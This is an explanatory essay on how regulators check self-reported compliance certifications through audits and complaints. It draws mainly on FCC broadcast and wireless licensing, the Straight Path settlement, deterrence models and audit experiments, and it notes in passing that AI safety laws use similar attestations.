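# Checking Self-Reported Compliance: Audits, Complaints and AI Safety Attestations

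## What a compliance certification is, and the two ways of checking it

A compliance certification (or attestation) is a signed statement by a regulated party that it has met a required condition. The condition may be a continuing duty of a licence holder, such as keeping certain documents open to the public, or a task with a deadline, such as building a radio network. A regulator that accepts certifications files them and treats the conditions as met without verifying each one, but it keeps the power to punish a signer whose statement turns out to be false. Tax, environmental and labour agencies all rely partly on certifications, and laws on the most capable AI models have begun to use versions of them.

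A certification is false if what it states is untrue, whatever its signer believed. Regulators find false certifications through audits and complaints. An audit is a check that the regulator, or an examiner it appoints, starts without waiting for an allegation. In a random audit, the regulator selects subjects by chance, so it can also use the results to estimate how common violations are. In a targeted audit, it selects subjects that show signs of risk. Complaint-driven detection starts when someone outside the regulator, such as a rival, a member of the public, an employee or a campaign group, reports a suspected violation.

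Whether an audit programme catches a given false certification depends on the audit probability (*p*), the chance that the regulator audits that certification, and the audit sensitivity (*d*), the chance that an audit of a false certification reveals the falsehood. Complaints depend on whether an outsider notices the violation and reports it. A regulator can set *p* more or less as its budget allows, but it has much less control over what outsiders notice.

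Regulators accept certifications mainly because the licensee has the information. A station manager knows what is in the station's filing cabinet, while an official in Washington would have to send someone to look. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) distinguish three ways an overseer can learn what an agent has done: direct monitoring, the agent's own report, and the report of a knowledgeable third party. Direct monitoring takes time and effort, which cancels much of the saving that justified delegating the work. The agent is best placed to know what happened but may be reluctant to share it. A third party saves the overseer the work of looking but may have its own reasons to mislead. Lupia and McCubbins write about legislators and bureaucrats, but a regulator facing thousands of licensees has the same three options, and a certification is a signed version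 of the agent's own report.

Workload also pushes agencies toward accepting certifications. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio and television stations. GAO's *FCC Can Further Improve Its Licensing Activities* (1983), a report by Congress's audit office, credited the commission with five years of improvement in its licensing procedures but still found processing delays, because new services had arrived and old ones had grown. One response was an order, FCC (1982), that let applicants to build a certain kind of FM booster station skip four questions on the form and submit "an appropriate certification" instead. Applicants planning to spend $500 or less did not need to submit even the certification.

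### The postcard renewal

The FCC's best-known experiment of this kind was in renewing broadcast licences. Under the Communications Act the commission may renew a licence only if it finds that renewal would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". For decades it had based that finding largely on what the station had broadcast, especially news, public affairs and other non-entertainment programmes. By 1980 a commercial television station had to fill in a 21-page form to renew its licence, and a non-commercial station a 15-page one. In July 1980 the FCC proposed replacing these forms with one the size of a postcard, and it adopted the plan in May 1981. Opponents sued, and Bork (1983) described the scheme in his opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Black Citizens for a Fair Media v. Federal Communications Commission*.

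The card's five questions covered the station's name and location, whether it had filed its annual employment reports, whether it complied with the limits on foreign ownership, whether any court or tribunal had made an adverse finding bearing on the licensee's character, and whether it had placed all the required documents in its public file, which anyone could inspect. None of the questions was about programmes, so licensees did not certify that their programming had been adequate. The FCC insisted that the duty to serve the community had not changed, but it would presume that a station had met this duty unless something suggested otherwise.

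Several checks supplemented the card. The FCC sent a long-form audit, essentially the old renewal form, to at least 5% of television and non-commercial radio stations, and it told the court that it was actually selecting 10%. Field staff inspected a random 10% of all stations each year, mostly to test technical operation but also to check that the public file contained the required material. Other staff investigated charges of misconduct and could audit a station whose application looked doubtful. Outsiders could still file a petition to deny (a formal request that the FCC refuse an application), lodge an informal objection, or complain.

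The long-form audit was narrower than the 5% figure suggests, because the FCC had exempted commercial radio, which accounted for about 8,100 of the country's 10,400 broadcast licences. If the 5% was a yearly share of the remaining stations, it came to some 115 audits, or about 1% of all licensees, the figure that Wright, the dissenting judge, used. Doubling the rate would still have left it near 2%. The two opinions also do not make it entirely clear whether the FCC drew its sample from all eligible stations every year or only from those whose licences were up for renewal. A television station with a five-year licence would have had roughly a 23% chance of at least one audit per term under the first reading and 5% under the second.

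### *Black Citizens for a Fair Media v. FCC*

The FCC defended the postcard by saying that most licensees met or exceeded its guidelines and that "the best vehicle for bringing violations to our attention has been public participation". The long forms had taken up a good deal of staff time and had led to hearings on few applications.

The challengers included Black Citizens for a Fair Media, the NAACP, the National Council of La Raza and, in a separate petition, Henry Geller. They argued that the FCC could not find that a station had served the public interest without asking what it had broadcast, and that relying on complaints shifted a statutory duty from the agency to the public. They also said the FCC was taking away the records people need to support a complaint. Radio stations now had to keep little more than an annual list of local issues and the programmes that had dealt with them.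 Television stations still kept a log of everything they aired, but the FCC had abolished the yearly form that sorted those logs into categories, so a viewer would have to analyse them at length to find out whether there was anything to complain about. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Deregulation of Radio* records the same objection to the FCC's wider loosening of radio rules in 1981. The challengers also thought too few stations would be audited for the threat to deter anybody.

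The court upheld the scheme by two votes to one. Bork held that the Act left the contents of the renewal form to the FCC, and that the card, audits, inspections and public input would together still give the commission enough information. He gave particular weight to the public's input. Viewers and listeners know what a station broadcasts, and about 3,000 of them had complained to the FCC about programming in the year to October 1981, not counting organised write-in campaigns. He reasoned that their silence about a station therefore "supports an inference", though not a conclusive one, that it has complied. He also thought the scheme would deter violations, because every licensee would know that some stations, though not how many, would be examined and could face severe sanctions. He conceded that the FCC's central prediction, that the card would secure as much compliance as the old form,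 was "not in itself rigorously deduced". But courts defer to an agency's predictive judgments, and in his view the FCC did not have to commission a study first.

Wright dissented, chiefly because the Act requires a finding "in the case of each application" and the FCC proposed to make no inquiry into the programming of 99% of them. He wrote that it was "absurd" to speak of deterrence by audit when nearly 80% of licensees were exempt from the audit, and when inspectors who did visit them would check only, as far as programming was concerned, whether the right papers were in the file. He called the argument from complaints a non sequitur, since complaints may reveal most of the violations an agency knows about and still miss most of those that occur. To rely on complaints, the FCC had to show that the public complains about most violators, and it had not tried. He doubted that it could, because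 taking part in the commission's proceedings takes time and money.

Wright has the stronger argument on that point, however one reads the statute. How strongly silence indicates compliance depends on the chance that a violation draws a complaint, and neither judge had a figure for it. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 100 stations are in violation and that nobody complains about a station that complies. If nine violators in ten draw a complaint, the FCC hears nothing about 91 stations, only one of which is a violator, so silence lowers the probability of a violation from 10% to about 1%. If only one violator in ten draws a complaint, the FCC hears nothing about 99 stations, nine of which are violators, so silence lowers the probability only to about 9%. The 3,000 complaints do not help to estimate the chance of a complaint, because a count of complaints does not show how many violations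 went unreported.

For television, at least, random audits could have supplied the missing figure by estimating how many stations fall short. The FCC could then have compared that estimate with the number it learned of through complaints. Neither opinion reports what the long-form audits found. The FCC could not make this comparison for commercial radio because it had no long-form audits.

The question about the public file was important because it was the only certification on the postcard that the complaint system depended on. Residents could hardly check a station's record against a file that was missing half its contents, so a false answer weakened the complaint system as well as concealing a paperwork offence. Random inspections partly covered this gap, at one station in ten each year.

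### Police patrols and fire alarms

The usual names for the two methods, "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight, come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a 1984 political science article by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz about how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. In police patrol oversight, Congress looks for trouble itself. In fire alarm oversight, it sets up procedures through which affected people can report trouble, and it responds when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz thought fire alarms were the more efficient choice for legislators. They therefore disagreed with critics who took the scarcity of patrols as a sign that Congress had given up supervising agencies. According to the Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication*, legal and political scholars have largely adopted the distinction.

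An audit is roughly a patrol, and a complaint is roughly a fire alarm. In the model Lupia and McCubbins built ten years later, an overseer can use patrols, alarms, both or neither, and an alarm is any signal from an informed party, including the agent under supervision. By that definition, a licensee's certification would itself be a fire alarm. Here the term covers only reports from someone other than the licensee, because the certification is what is being checked.

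The larger difference is who notices the problem. The alarm in the 1984 article works because an agency that goes wrong tends to hurt someone who knows about it and has a representative to call. A licensee's breach may hurt nobody in particular, or nobody who can trace the harm to its source. The postcard scheme partly reflected this, since the FCC relied on audiences to notice problems with programming, which they could see and hear, but sent its own inspectors to examine the transmitters.

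Lupia and McCubbins also warn that anyone who passes on information has an opportunity to lie, so the overseer has to ask whether the informant has a reason to. This applies to complainants with something to gain as much as to licensees with something to hide. For simplicity, their model assumes that any untrue statement is a lie. Regulators cannot use that rule, because certifications can be wrong in different ways, some easier to detect than others.

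### How certifications fail

The simplest failure is that the licensee files nothing. The regulator can detect this without an audit or complaint by comparing the list of licences about to expire with the list of forms received, so penalties can be routine. CommLawCenter's *Broadcasters Catch a Break on License Renewal Advertising Certification* gives the FCC's base fine for a late renewal as $3,000, with another $4,000 for unauthorised operation, because most stations that forget to file keep broadcasting after their licence lapses. The check works only if the regulator knows who had to file. That is easy with licences, which the regulator issued, and harder where a legal duty falls on any company that crosses some threshold.

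The other failures are false certifications, which look exactly like true ones on the completed form. A licensee may file a false statement knowingly or in good faith, and the FCC's truthfulness rule treats the two cases separately. The old version of the rule prohibited misrepresentations and wilful omissions in written statements. FCC's *Truthful Statements* (2003) replaced it with two prohibitions. The first covers written or oral statements of fact that are intentionally incorrect or misleading in some material respect. The second covers written statements made without a reasonable basis for believing them correct, and it requires no proof of a lie. Radio World's *Don't Lie to the Commission* told broadcasters that they now had a duty of due diligence, which included taking active steps to establish that their submissions were true.

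CommLawBlog's *From the FCC Police Blotter* (2012) describes a licensee that the FCC cited for a violation in June 2011. In August the licensee submitted a certification on the violation, which it had supposedly corrected, but in October the violation turned up again. The FCC proposed a $25,000 fine for the incorrect statement alone. It did not accuse the licensee of lying, but said that the licensee had failed to exercise "even minimal diligence" before certifying.

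A signer who certifies in good faith without checking has therefore broken the rule, while one who checked properly and was still wrong has not. In both cases the certification is false and the condition is unmet, so both matter equally to a regulator whose aim is to get the condition met rather than to punish someone.

The signature lets the regulator hold the signer responsible for a false certification. The Communications Act requires the applicant or licensee to sign applications and statements of fact, and FCC's *Truthful written statements and responses to Commission* (2003) lets the commission demand further written statements that bear on whether to grant, refuse or revoke a broadcast licence. A false statement is an offence separate from any breach it concealed. Bork noted that a station which certified a complete public file without having one would commit "a serious violation",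 and he counted fines and the loss of licences among the sanctions that made the postcard system credible. Outside communications law, a general federal statute (section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code) makes it a crime to lie knowingly and wilfully to a federal agency about a material fact.

These sanctions mainly affect people who might lie or neglect to check, and they apply only after someone has found the falsehood. When it proposed the 2003 rule, the FCC wrote that it "relies heavily on the truthfulness and accuracy of information submitted to us", and that in its experience the vast majority of those dealing with it understood their obligations. It had said much the same about broadcasters in 1980. But an agency knows only about the violations that come to its attention, and it does not detect the three kinds of false certification equally often. A deliberate liar can prepare documents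 to match the lie, which lowers the sensitivity of any audit limited to documents, but colleagues may know the truth and report it. A careless signer has usually prepared nothing, so an auditor who asks for the supporting records will probably find none. Nobody inside the company knows about an honest mistake, so unless the error is visible from outside, it will be found only if an auditor tests the condition itself.

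## How a regulator processes a certification it does not inspect

A buildout requirement sets a date by which the holder of a radio licence must build its network or serve a set share of its area. A holder that misses the date loses the licence. The requirement is meant to stop companies from leaving scarce frequencies idle. The FCC attaches buildout requirements to most wireless services, from mobile phone networks to the two-way radios that firms use to dispatch vehicles, and it relies on licensees to certify that they have met them. GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2014) traced what happened to these certifications in five of the roughly 45 services.

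Some requirements leave more to judgment than others. A firm with a dispatch radio system had to put it into operation within 12 months. A mobile phone company with one of the larger licences had to reach a third of the people in its area within five years and two thirds within ten. Holders of licences at 39 GHz, a band for fixed links that often connect phone masts to the rest of a network, had ten years to provide "substantial service". FCC regulations define this as service that is "sound, favorable, and substantially above a level of mediocre service".

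### From reminder letter to termination

The FCC issues and tracks wireless licences in a database called the Universal Licensing System, which sends the licensee a reminder letter about 90 days before a deadline. From then until 15 days after the deadline, the licensee can file a notification that it has met the requirement. A licensee that cannot finish in time must request an extension before the deadline. One that has finished but missed the filing window can ask for a waiver until 30 days after the deadline.

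Thirty days after the deadline, the database moves any licence without a notification into "termination pending" status, and the FCC lists it in a weekly public notice. The holder then has 30 days to file a petition for reconsideration, which must show that it built on time and explain why it did not file. If it does nothing, the database terminates the licence about 60 days after the deadline and backdates the termination to the deadline. The FCC can then offer the frequencies to somebody else. Since February 2006 these steps have run automatically, without a decision by an official.

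A licence ends automatically if the licensee fails to build in time, under a rule that has not changed since 2007, according to *Construction and coverage requirements* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. The database has no independent information about building, so it terminates licences whose holders have not filed. It can therefore terminate the licence of someone who built but did not file, or leave a licence active for someone who filed without building.

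Some licensees build but forget to file, and the process has several effective ways to help them. Across the five services, the database listed 405 licences as having met their requirement late, about 2% of all those listed as met. GAO looked into 90 of these and found an explanation, such as a successful petition or waiver, for all but four.

Other licensees may certify that they have built when they have not. Their licences legally ended on the deadline, but the database shows the requirement as met and the licences as active, and no later step would reveal the error. The FCC therefore catches nearly every missing certification, at very little cost, but it accepts a false one unless someone has another reason to question it.

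### Automatic acceptance and staff review

The scrutiny a notification received depended on the type of licence. The FCC assigns site-based licences without an auction, for particular transmitters and frequencies, and the database accepted their notifications automatically. FCC officials told GAO that no formal review was necessary because the licensee was certifying that it had met the conditions in the licence. This reasoning is circular if it is meant to show that the licensee can be believed. It makes more sense if it means that an official reading the notification would have no judgement to make, because a site-based licence already specifies what the holder must build.

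Auctioned licences cover a whole area and give the holder more freedom in what to build there, so the FCC asked for evidence. Mobile phone companies had to submit coverage maps and other supporting documents, and staff reviewed these and could ask for more. Reviews could take years. When GAO collected its data in September 2013, 24 notifications for licences at 220 MHz, a band for paging and two-way radio, were still awaiting a decision. Of these, 19 had been waiting for four years or more, and all 19 claimed substantial service. The FCC attributed the delay to limited resources, other priorities and the novel legal and technical questions the filings raised.

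If this review counts as an audit, its audit probability *p* is 1, since staff looked at every filing. Its sensitivity *d* depends on the kind of violation. A reviewer can see that a map covers too few people or that a described service falls short of the standard, so staff review is fairly good at catching licensees who misunderstand the requirement. It is poor at catching those who invent their compliance, because the licensee drew the map, and a competent map of a network that does not exist looks much like a map of one that does.

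Neither route included inspecting the equipment. The FCC did not "send teams out to determine the extent of a licensee's buildout", as GAO put it, and had no comprehensive programme for monitoring compliance within or across services. An earlier audit of land mobile radio licences had relied largely on a second letter to the licensees. GAO mentions only in a footnote that the FCC could also act on complaints from third parties.

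Staff paid more attention to licensees that admitted to being late than to many that claimed to have finished. They examined every extension request and could grant an extension only if the delay was due to causes beyond the licensee's control, such as a lack of suitable equipment on the market, but not trouble with financing. A site-based licensee that claimed to have built on time did not have to convince staff that it had.

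### What licensees must file in 2026

The FCC's *Guidance to 2.5 GHz Rural Tribal Window Licensees on Demonstrating Compliance* (2026) explains what service Native American tribes must show under licences that cover areas of rural tribal land. More than 150 of these licensees face a final deadline in October 2026. A tribe that runs a mobile service, or a service that connects many customers to a central station, must show reliable coverage of 80% of the population in its area. A tribe that runs links between fixed points needs one link for every 25,000 people.

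A tribe with several base stations must file the coordinates of each one, the area's population and the share of it within reliable coverage, the signal level at the edge of coverage, a map of the combined coverage, and a link budget. A link budget calculates the power that reaches the receiver by adding antenna gains to the transmitter's power and subtracting the losses along the way. A tribe with a single base station instead reports the effective power that leaves the antenna, which is transmitter output minus cable loss plus antenna gain. For example, an output of 43 dBm, a cable loss of 2 dB and an antenna gain of 17 dBi give 58 dBm.

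Staff of the FCC's Broadband Division review every one of these filings, and they can request more information or return the application. A reviewer can redo the calculation and notice that a claimed signal could not reach the edge of the map, which would expose an honest mistake or a careless estimate. But the result is the same whether or not the transmitter has been installed, so the guidance overstates what the technical details can do when it describes them as information that "permits staff to confirm that the final performance benchmark is actually being met". The coordinates are more useful for detecting an invented network, but only if somebody goes to the location to check.

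The second document is a January 2026 notice on 700 MHz licences in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal. Licensees must use electronic maps and technical documentation to "certify and demonstrate" that they cover a set share of their licence area or its population. A licensee that has fallen short must describe and certify the areas it does serve. The FCC expects 200 responses, each taking 15 hours, at a total cost of $180,000 a year, or about $900 per response.

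Neither document mentions a site visit, a signal test or a random audit. Both are about filing, so the omission does not prove that the FCC never inspects anything. But they suggest that the FCC still ordinarily checks area licences the way GAO described, by having an official read the documents the licensee sends. Neither document covers site-based licences.

### What the 75% measures

GAO analysed 26,217 licences with buildout requirements due by the end of 2012. The two site-based services had so many licences that GAO included only new ones with requirements due in 2012. The database listed the requirement as met for 19,582 licences, or 75%.

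| Service | Licences | Requirement listed as met | Terminated for not meeting it | Licences with an extension request | Share of extension requests granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone (broadband PCS), auctioned | 3,558 | 88% | 2% | 5% | 42% |
| 220 MHz, auctioned | 963 | 19% | 55% | 50% | 54% |
| 39 GHz, auctioned | 1,672 | 50% | 29% | 100% | 83% |
| Fixed microwave links, site-based | 10,478 | 60% | 21% | under 1% | 61% |
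| Private land mobile radio, site-based | 9,546 | 96% | 3% | under 1% | 96% |
| All five | 26,217 | 75% | 14% | 9% | 74% |

The figures for 220 MHz and 39 GHz were low because manufacturers were not supplying enough suitable equipment for either band. The fixed microwave figure was low partly because a single licensee held 1,955 of the 2,179 terminated licences. GAO also counted a site-based licence as meeting the requirement only if its holder had met it for every frequency, so the 60% excludes another 1,216 microwave licences with some frequencies in use.

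The 75% figure understates how often licensees certified. It includes 1,459 licences that never reached the deadline, usually because the holder had cancelled them first. Excluding them raises the figure to 79%.

A more serious problem is that both figures measure how often the FCC accepted certifications, not how often they were true. GAO examined whether the FCC followed its own process, and found that it did. It tested whether the database was a reliable record of filings and decisions, but not whether the networks existed. Its outcome tables have categories for licences terminated by the FCC, cancelled by their holders or expired, but none for false certifications.

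If a fraction *f* of the accepted certifications is false, the share of licences whose holders really met the requirement is 0.75 × (1 − *f*), plus any whose holders built but never got a certification accepted. If *f* were 10%, 1,958 of the 19,582 certifications would be false and the true rate would be about 67%, but every number in the table would be the same. Comparing services does not show how many certifications are false either. Land mobile radio may have scored 96% because a dispatch system is cheap and firms want one anyway, or because the database accepted whatever they filed, and the data fit both explanations.

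The terminations are some evidence that licensees are honest, because holders of 2,505 site-based licences let them lapse although the database would have accepted an unsupported notification. But one company accounts for 1,955 of those licences, and some of the other holders may have stopped needing theirs. Giving up a licence also cost little, since a new one for a private microwave link cost $270 in fees in 2013. The terminations are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do to keep a licence worth millions.

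Extensions matter because they give a licensee that will miss its deadline an honest alternative to false certification. Holders of 9% of the licences asked for one, and the FCC granted 74% of the requests. Officials attributed the high rate to informal talks beforehand, which discouraged weak requests, while one expert told GAO that past extensions had created the impression that the FCC did not really enforce its deadlines. Refusing requests also has a drawback, since a licensee denied more time must build quickly, give up the licence or lie. The FCC refused every extension request for 107 mobile phone licences, but the database still listed 43 of them as meeting the requirement. Those 43 certifications would be a sensible place to start checking, although GAO's data contain no evidence that they were false, and a looming deadline does make companies build faster.

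### Testing the case for self-certification

GAO interviewed ten licensees, nine industry associations and nine experts on spectrum policy. Many thought self-certification appropriate. Their main reasons were that the notifications are public, that licensees know best what they have built, and that the FCC has too many licences and too few staff to do anything else. Most of those interviewed were licensees or bodies that represent them. Their reasons may still be right, but GAO warned against generalising from the interviews.

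The claim about publicity was tested in November 2015, when an anonymous report accused Straight Path, a company with a large portfolio of 39 GHz licences, of claiming substantial service for systems it had never built. The FCC investigated, and ended the investigation with a settlement in January 2017. The settlement, *In the Matter of Straight Path Communications Inc*, reports that lawyers hired by the company concluded that equipment had been installed at the sites, but probably only "for a short period of time at each location", and found no evidence that any of it was still there. Straight Path argued that its filings had satisfied the rules and that the FCC had accepted them.

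The case, which involved about 1,000 licences, ended in what FCC (2018) called the largest civil penalty ever paid to the Treasury to resolve an FCC investigation. Straight Path paid $15 million, gave up 196 licences and had to sell the rest, with 20% of the proceeds going to the government. Verizon bought the remaining licences, and the government's share was $614.3 million, which implies a price of about $3.1 billion.

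These licences were auctioned, so they had gone through the stricter route, with documents and staff review. The settlement did not decide whether the original certifications were false. If the lawyers were right, some may have been literally accurate on the day someone signed them, and an inspector who came that week would have found equipment in place. A visit a few months later might have found nothing, so whether even a physical inspection detects a problem can depend on its timing.

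Publicity did eventually help, because the filings named sites that a sceptic could compare with what was there. But it took a long time, and there had been earlier hints. In July 2013, more than two years before the anonymous report, IDT told its stockholders in its *Information Statement Pursuant to Section 14(c)* that the subsidiary holding the licences, then called IDT Spectrum, provided "only a limited amount of service over its spectrum". IDT Spectrum was also one of the ten licensees that GAO interviewed. GAO does not say who held the 839 licences at 39 GHz that it counted as met, so it is unclear how many were IDT's.

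Publicity also helps only if outsiders can see a breach, and few people would notice that a 39 GHz link was missing, because such links mostly carry traffic inside other companies' networks. A rival that wants the frequencies may check, as in the later dispute over EchoStar's network, but it is hard to think of anyone who would check thousands of dispatch radios and microwave links.

The argument from knowledge faces a difficulty that Lupia and McCubbins raised. The party that knows most may be reluctant to share what it knows, and here a licensee that honestly reported a failure would lose its licence.

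The strongest argument for not inspecting is the number of licences. The FCC had nearly two million wireless licences and just over 1,700 staff for all its work, so it could not inspect every network, but it could have inspected some. Three industry associations, two experts and a licensee told GAO that the FCC could strengthen self-certification with more visible enforcement, for instance through spot checks, and one of the experts said the checks should be random. GAO made no recommendation.

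A random sample doesn't need to be large, because its precision depends far more on the number of checks than on the number of licences. If the FCC had inspected 400 of the accepted certifications at random, about 2% of the total, and found 10% of those false, it could have estimated the true rate at roughly 7% to 13%, assuming the inspections were reliable.

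## How often to audit, and whom to choose

A regulator can use a random sample to estimate how many certifications are false. Discouraging false certification is a separate problem, because it depends on what a licensee expects to gain and lose by signing. Economists usually approach it through deterrence theory, which goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. For certifications, this assumption gives a condition that is simple to calculate.

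### When false certification pays

Suppose a licensee can save an amount *g* by ignoring a condition and certifying that it has met it. The chance of detection is the audit probability *p* times the audit sensitivity *d*. If the regulator detects the falsehood, it imposes a fine *F* and takes away something worth *L*, such as the licence. False certification does not pay when the expected loss exceeds the gain:

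*p* × *d* × (*F* + *L*) > *g*

Suppose a licensee gains 2 million by lying, the fine is 1 million and audit sensitivity is 0.5. If the fine is the only penalty, the expected loss is 0.5 million even when the regulator audits every certification, so lying still pays. Even if every audit were perfect, the licensee would come out 1 million ahead. If the licensee could also lose a licence worth 50 million, the regulator needs an audit rate *p* such that *p* × 0.5 × 51 exceeds 2, which means auditing more than about 7.8% of certifications. The FCC's 5% rate for broadcast audits would have been too low.

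*L* depends on what the regulator actually takes, which may be less than the law allows. Straight Path had to sell its licences but kept 80% of the proceeds. If the licensee in the example expects to lose only a fifth of its licence's value, *L* is 10 million and the required audit rate rises to 36%.

The condition assumes that the licensee is risk neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome. Fewer audits would be enough to deter a cautious company, while a company close to bankruptcy may ignore a fine it could never pay. The condition also assumes that the licensee knows *p* and *d*, which few licensees do. Finally, it treats detection and punishment as interchangeable, as if a regulator could halve its audits, double its penalties and deter just as many licensees. But *Sending a Message* (Short, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) reports that scholars broadly agree that the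 chance of detection matters more than the size of the penalty.

A further assumption is that the licensee can still comply. A company that has reached its buildout deadline without a network will lose its licence if it tells the truth. If it lies and is caught, it loses the same licence and pays the fine, so lying risks only an extra 1 million for a chance to keep 50 million. To deter this lie, the chance of detection would have to exceed 50/51, or 98%, which is impossible with an audit sensitivity of 0.5. At that sensitivity and an audit rate of 8%, the fine would have to exceed 1.2 billion. The threat of an audit therefore works mainly before the deadline, when the company can still build the network and building it costs less than the risk of lying. After the deadline, the regulator needs either much heavier penalties or a way for the company to admit failure and lose less.

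### Making it cheaper to confess

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell model a regulator that charges violators who confess a fixed penalty equal to, or slightly below, the penalty they could expect on average if they kept quiet. With a 5% chance of detection and a total loss of 51 million if caught, silence costs 2.55 million on average, so violators would prefer to confess if the penalty for confessing were 2.5 million. Deterrence would hardly change, because breaking the rule would cost nearly as much as before. The regulator would not have to look for anyone who had confessed, and it would learn which conditions were still unmet.

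How much self-reporting saves depends on how the regulator finds violators. If 100 of 1,000 licensees confess and the regulator audits 10% of the rest, it conducts 90 audits instead of 100. The saving is larger where the authorities know that an offence has occurred and would otherwise have to search for the culprit. Arun Malik pointed out in *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution* (1993) that a regulator using self-reporting can audit less often but must punish more often, because it penalises everyone who confesses. If imposing penalties is expensive, for instance because companies contest them, self-reporting may not save anything.

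The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has applied the idea since 1995, when it adopted a policy of reducing penalties for companies that report their own violations. But lower penalties cannot replace audits. If *p* in the example falls to 1%, the expected cost of staying silent falls to 255,000, and a licensee who compares the two amounts would not pay 2.5 million to confess. The regulator could cut its charge to 250,000, but then a licensee could skip a 2 million obligation, confess, and come out 1.75 million ahead. With no audits, confessing would be attractive only if it were free. *Sending a Message* shares two authors with a 2010 study that concluded from data that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

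The FCC's buildout rules make it very expensive for a licensee to admit that it missed the deadline. In the example, admitting this costs the licensee 50 million, while a false certification costs 2.55 million on average. An extension makes telling the truth less expensive, but only for a licensee that qualifies and asks in time.

### Auditing past violators more often

Winston Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) explained why most American firms seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, even though inspections were infrequent and fines were rare. In its model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. It seldom inspects firms in the lenient group and punishes them lightly or not at all, but it moves any violator it catches there into a strict group, with frequent inspections and higher fines. A firm in the strict group complies partly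 to avoid fines and partly to return to the lenient group, which it can do after an inspection finds it in compliance.

Suppose the regulator inspects 5% of the lenient group each year without fining anyone, and 40% of the strict group with a fine of 1 million for violations. Inspections always reveal violations, and firms value a cost next year at 95% of the same cost today. Compliance costs one firm 1.5 million a year. If the firm looked only one year ahead, it would violate even in the strict group, where the expected fine is 400,000. But if it keeps violating, it stays in the strict group, and its expected fines add up to 8 million in today's money. If it complies there instead, it is released after an inspection, which takes two and a half years on average, and its expected cost, including any later returns to the strict group, is about 6.1 million. So the firm complies in the strict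 group, even though a year of compliance costs more than the fine.

Once back in the lenient group, however, the firm violates again because it faces no fine there. It spends an average of 20 years in the lenient group for every two and a half in the strict one, so it complies about one year in nine. That is still better than if the regulator spread the same inspections evenly. Inspections would then cover about 9% of firms a year, the expected fine would be about 89,000, and this firm would never comply.

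Harrington's scheme suits conditions that licensees certify repeatedly, such as keeping a complete public file. It is less useful for a single buildout deadline, unless the company holds other licences whose certifications the regulator can start auditing. The scheme also depends on the regulator having caught violators, so a company that lies well keeps a clean record and faces fewer audits.

### How people respond to the chance of an audit

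In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) tested these ideas on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authorities thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The following year they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

Evasion varied enormously depending on who reported the income. The working-paper version of *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* put evasion at 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer, had also reported to the authorities, and at 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so overall evasion was about 2%, and nearly nine tenths of it came from the 5% of income that only taxpayers reported. According to NBER's summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), the economists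 concluded that evasion is low mainly because third-party reporting makes cheating difficult, not because taxpayers are reluctant to cheat.

A certification that the regulator cannot compare with outside data resembles self-reported income. The Danish figure of 37% is a share of income, which could reflect large omissions by a few people or small ones by many, so it does not imply that 37% of such certifications are false. It also includes only the evasion that auditors found, and people with a lot of self-reported income may differ from other taxpayers.

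The experiment supports the idea that *p* affects behaviour. Kleven and colleagues found that being audited substantially raised people's self-reported income the next year, apparently because they now thought detection more likely. The threatening letters also raised self-reported income, and raised it more when they stated a higher probability of an audit.

Short and colleagues tested letters on contractors who had not yet signed a certification. Under an EPA rule, contractors who disturb paint in homes, childcare facilities and preschools built before 1978 must obtain a Lead-Safe Certification. To get it, a contractor attests that its employees have the right training and that it will assign a trained renovator to every job involving lead paint. Few contractors get certified, and the EPA inspects less than 0.5% of renovators a year, in about 1,100 lead-paint inspections. The maximum penalty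 at the time of the experiment was $40,576 per violation, so the expected fine for one violation was at most about $200 a year.

In early 2023 the EPA's regional office sent letters to 20,000 uncertified contractors in California and nothing to another 5,000. The researchers randomly assigned each recipient one of four versions. All four explained the rule and how to get certified, and three added a further message.

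| Letter | Added message | Newly certified after four months, out of 5,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The EPA prioritises inspections of uncertified firms, and many of those inspected pay penalties | 238 | 4.8% |
| Baseline | None | 200 | 4.0% |
| Normative | Lead paint harms children and adults, whose health depends on the contractor | 163 | 3.3% |
| Market incentives | Home Depot, a large retailer, hires only certified contractors for this work | 124 | 2.5% |
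| No letter | – | 11 | 0.2% |

The deterrence letter worked best, although the EPA had not added any inspections. Most of its effect came from telling contractors about the rule, since the baseline letter alone raised certification from 0.2% to 4.0%. The warning helped only with contractors who had never held a certificate, 3.3% of whom signed up, compared with 2.2% after the baseline letter. It made no significant difference among those whose certificates had lapsed. Short and colleagues suggest that these contractors may already have known how unlikely an inspection was. They also warn that the effect could fade as others find out, and that large companies with lawyers might react differently to a threat the agency cannot back up.

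The experiment measured how many contractors signed, not whether their certifications were true. A contractor alarmed by the letter could have certified without training anybody and still counted as a success. A regulator that uses threats to get more certifications therefore needs to audit them afterwards, or it may just collect more false ones.

Kjetil Telle came closer to measuring false reports in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Regulations* (2013), which used a small field experiment with Norwegian firms. Inspectors found more violations on visits than firms reported in self-audits, which Telle took as evidence that some firms had reported evasively. Announcing more frequent inspections had no detectable effect on compliance, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. Firms did comply better after an inspector had visited, which is a reason not to rely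 on threats alone. Unlike a letter, a visit also lets the inspector point out violations that the firm did not know about.

### What a sample can establish

Let *q* be the share of certifications that are false, and assume for the moment that an audit always exposes a false one. The chance that a single random audit finds nothing wrong is 1 − *q*. The chance that *n* audits all find nothing wrong is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of finding at least one false certification is:

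1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

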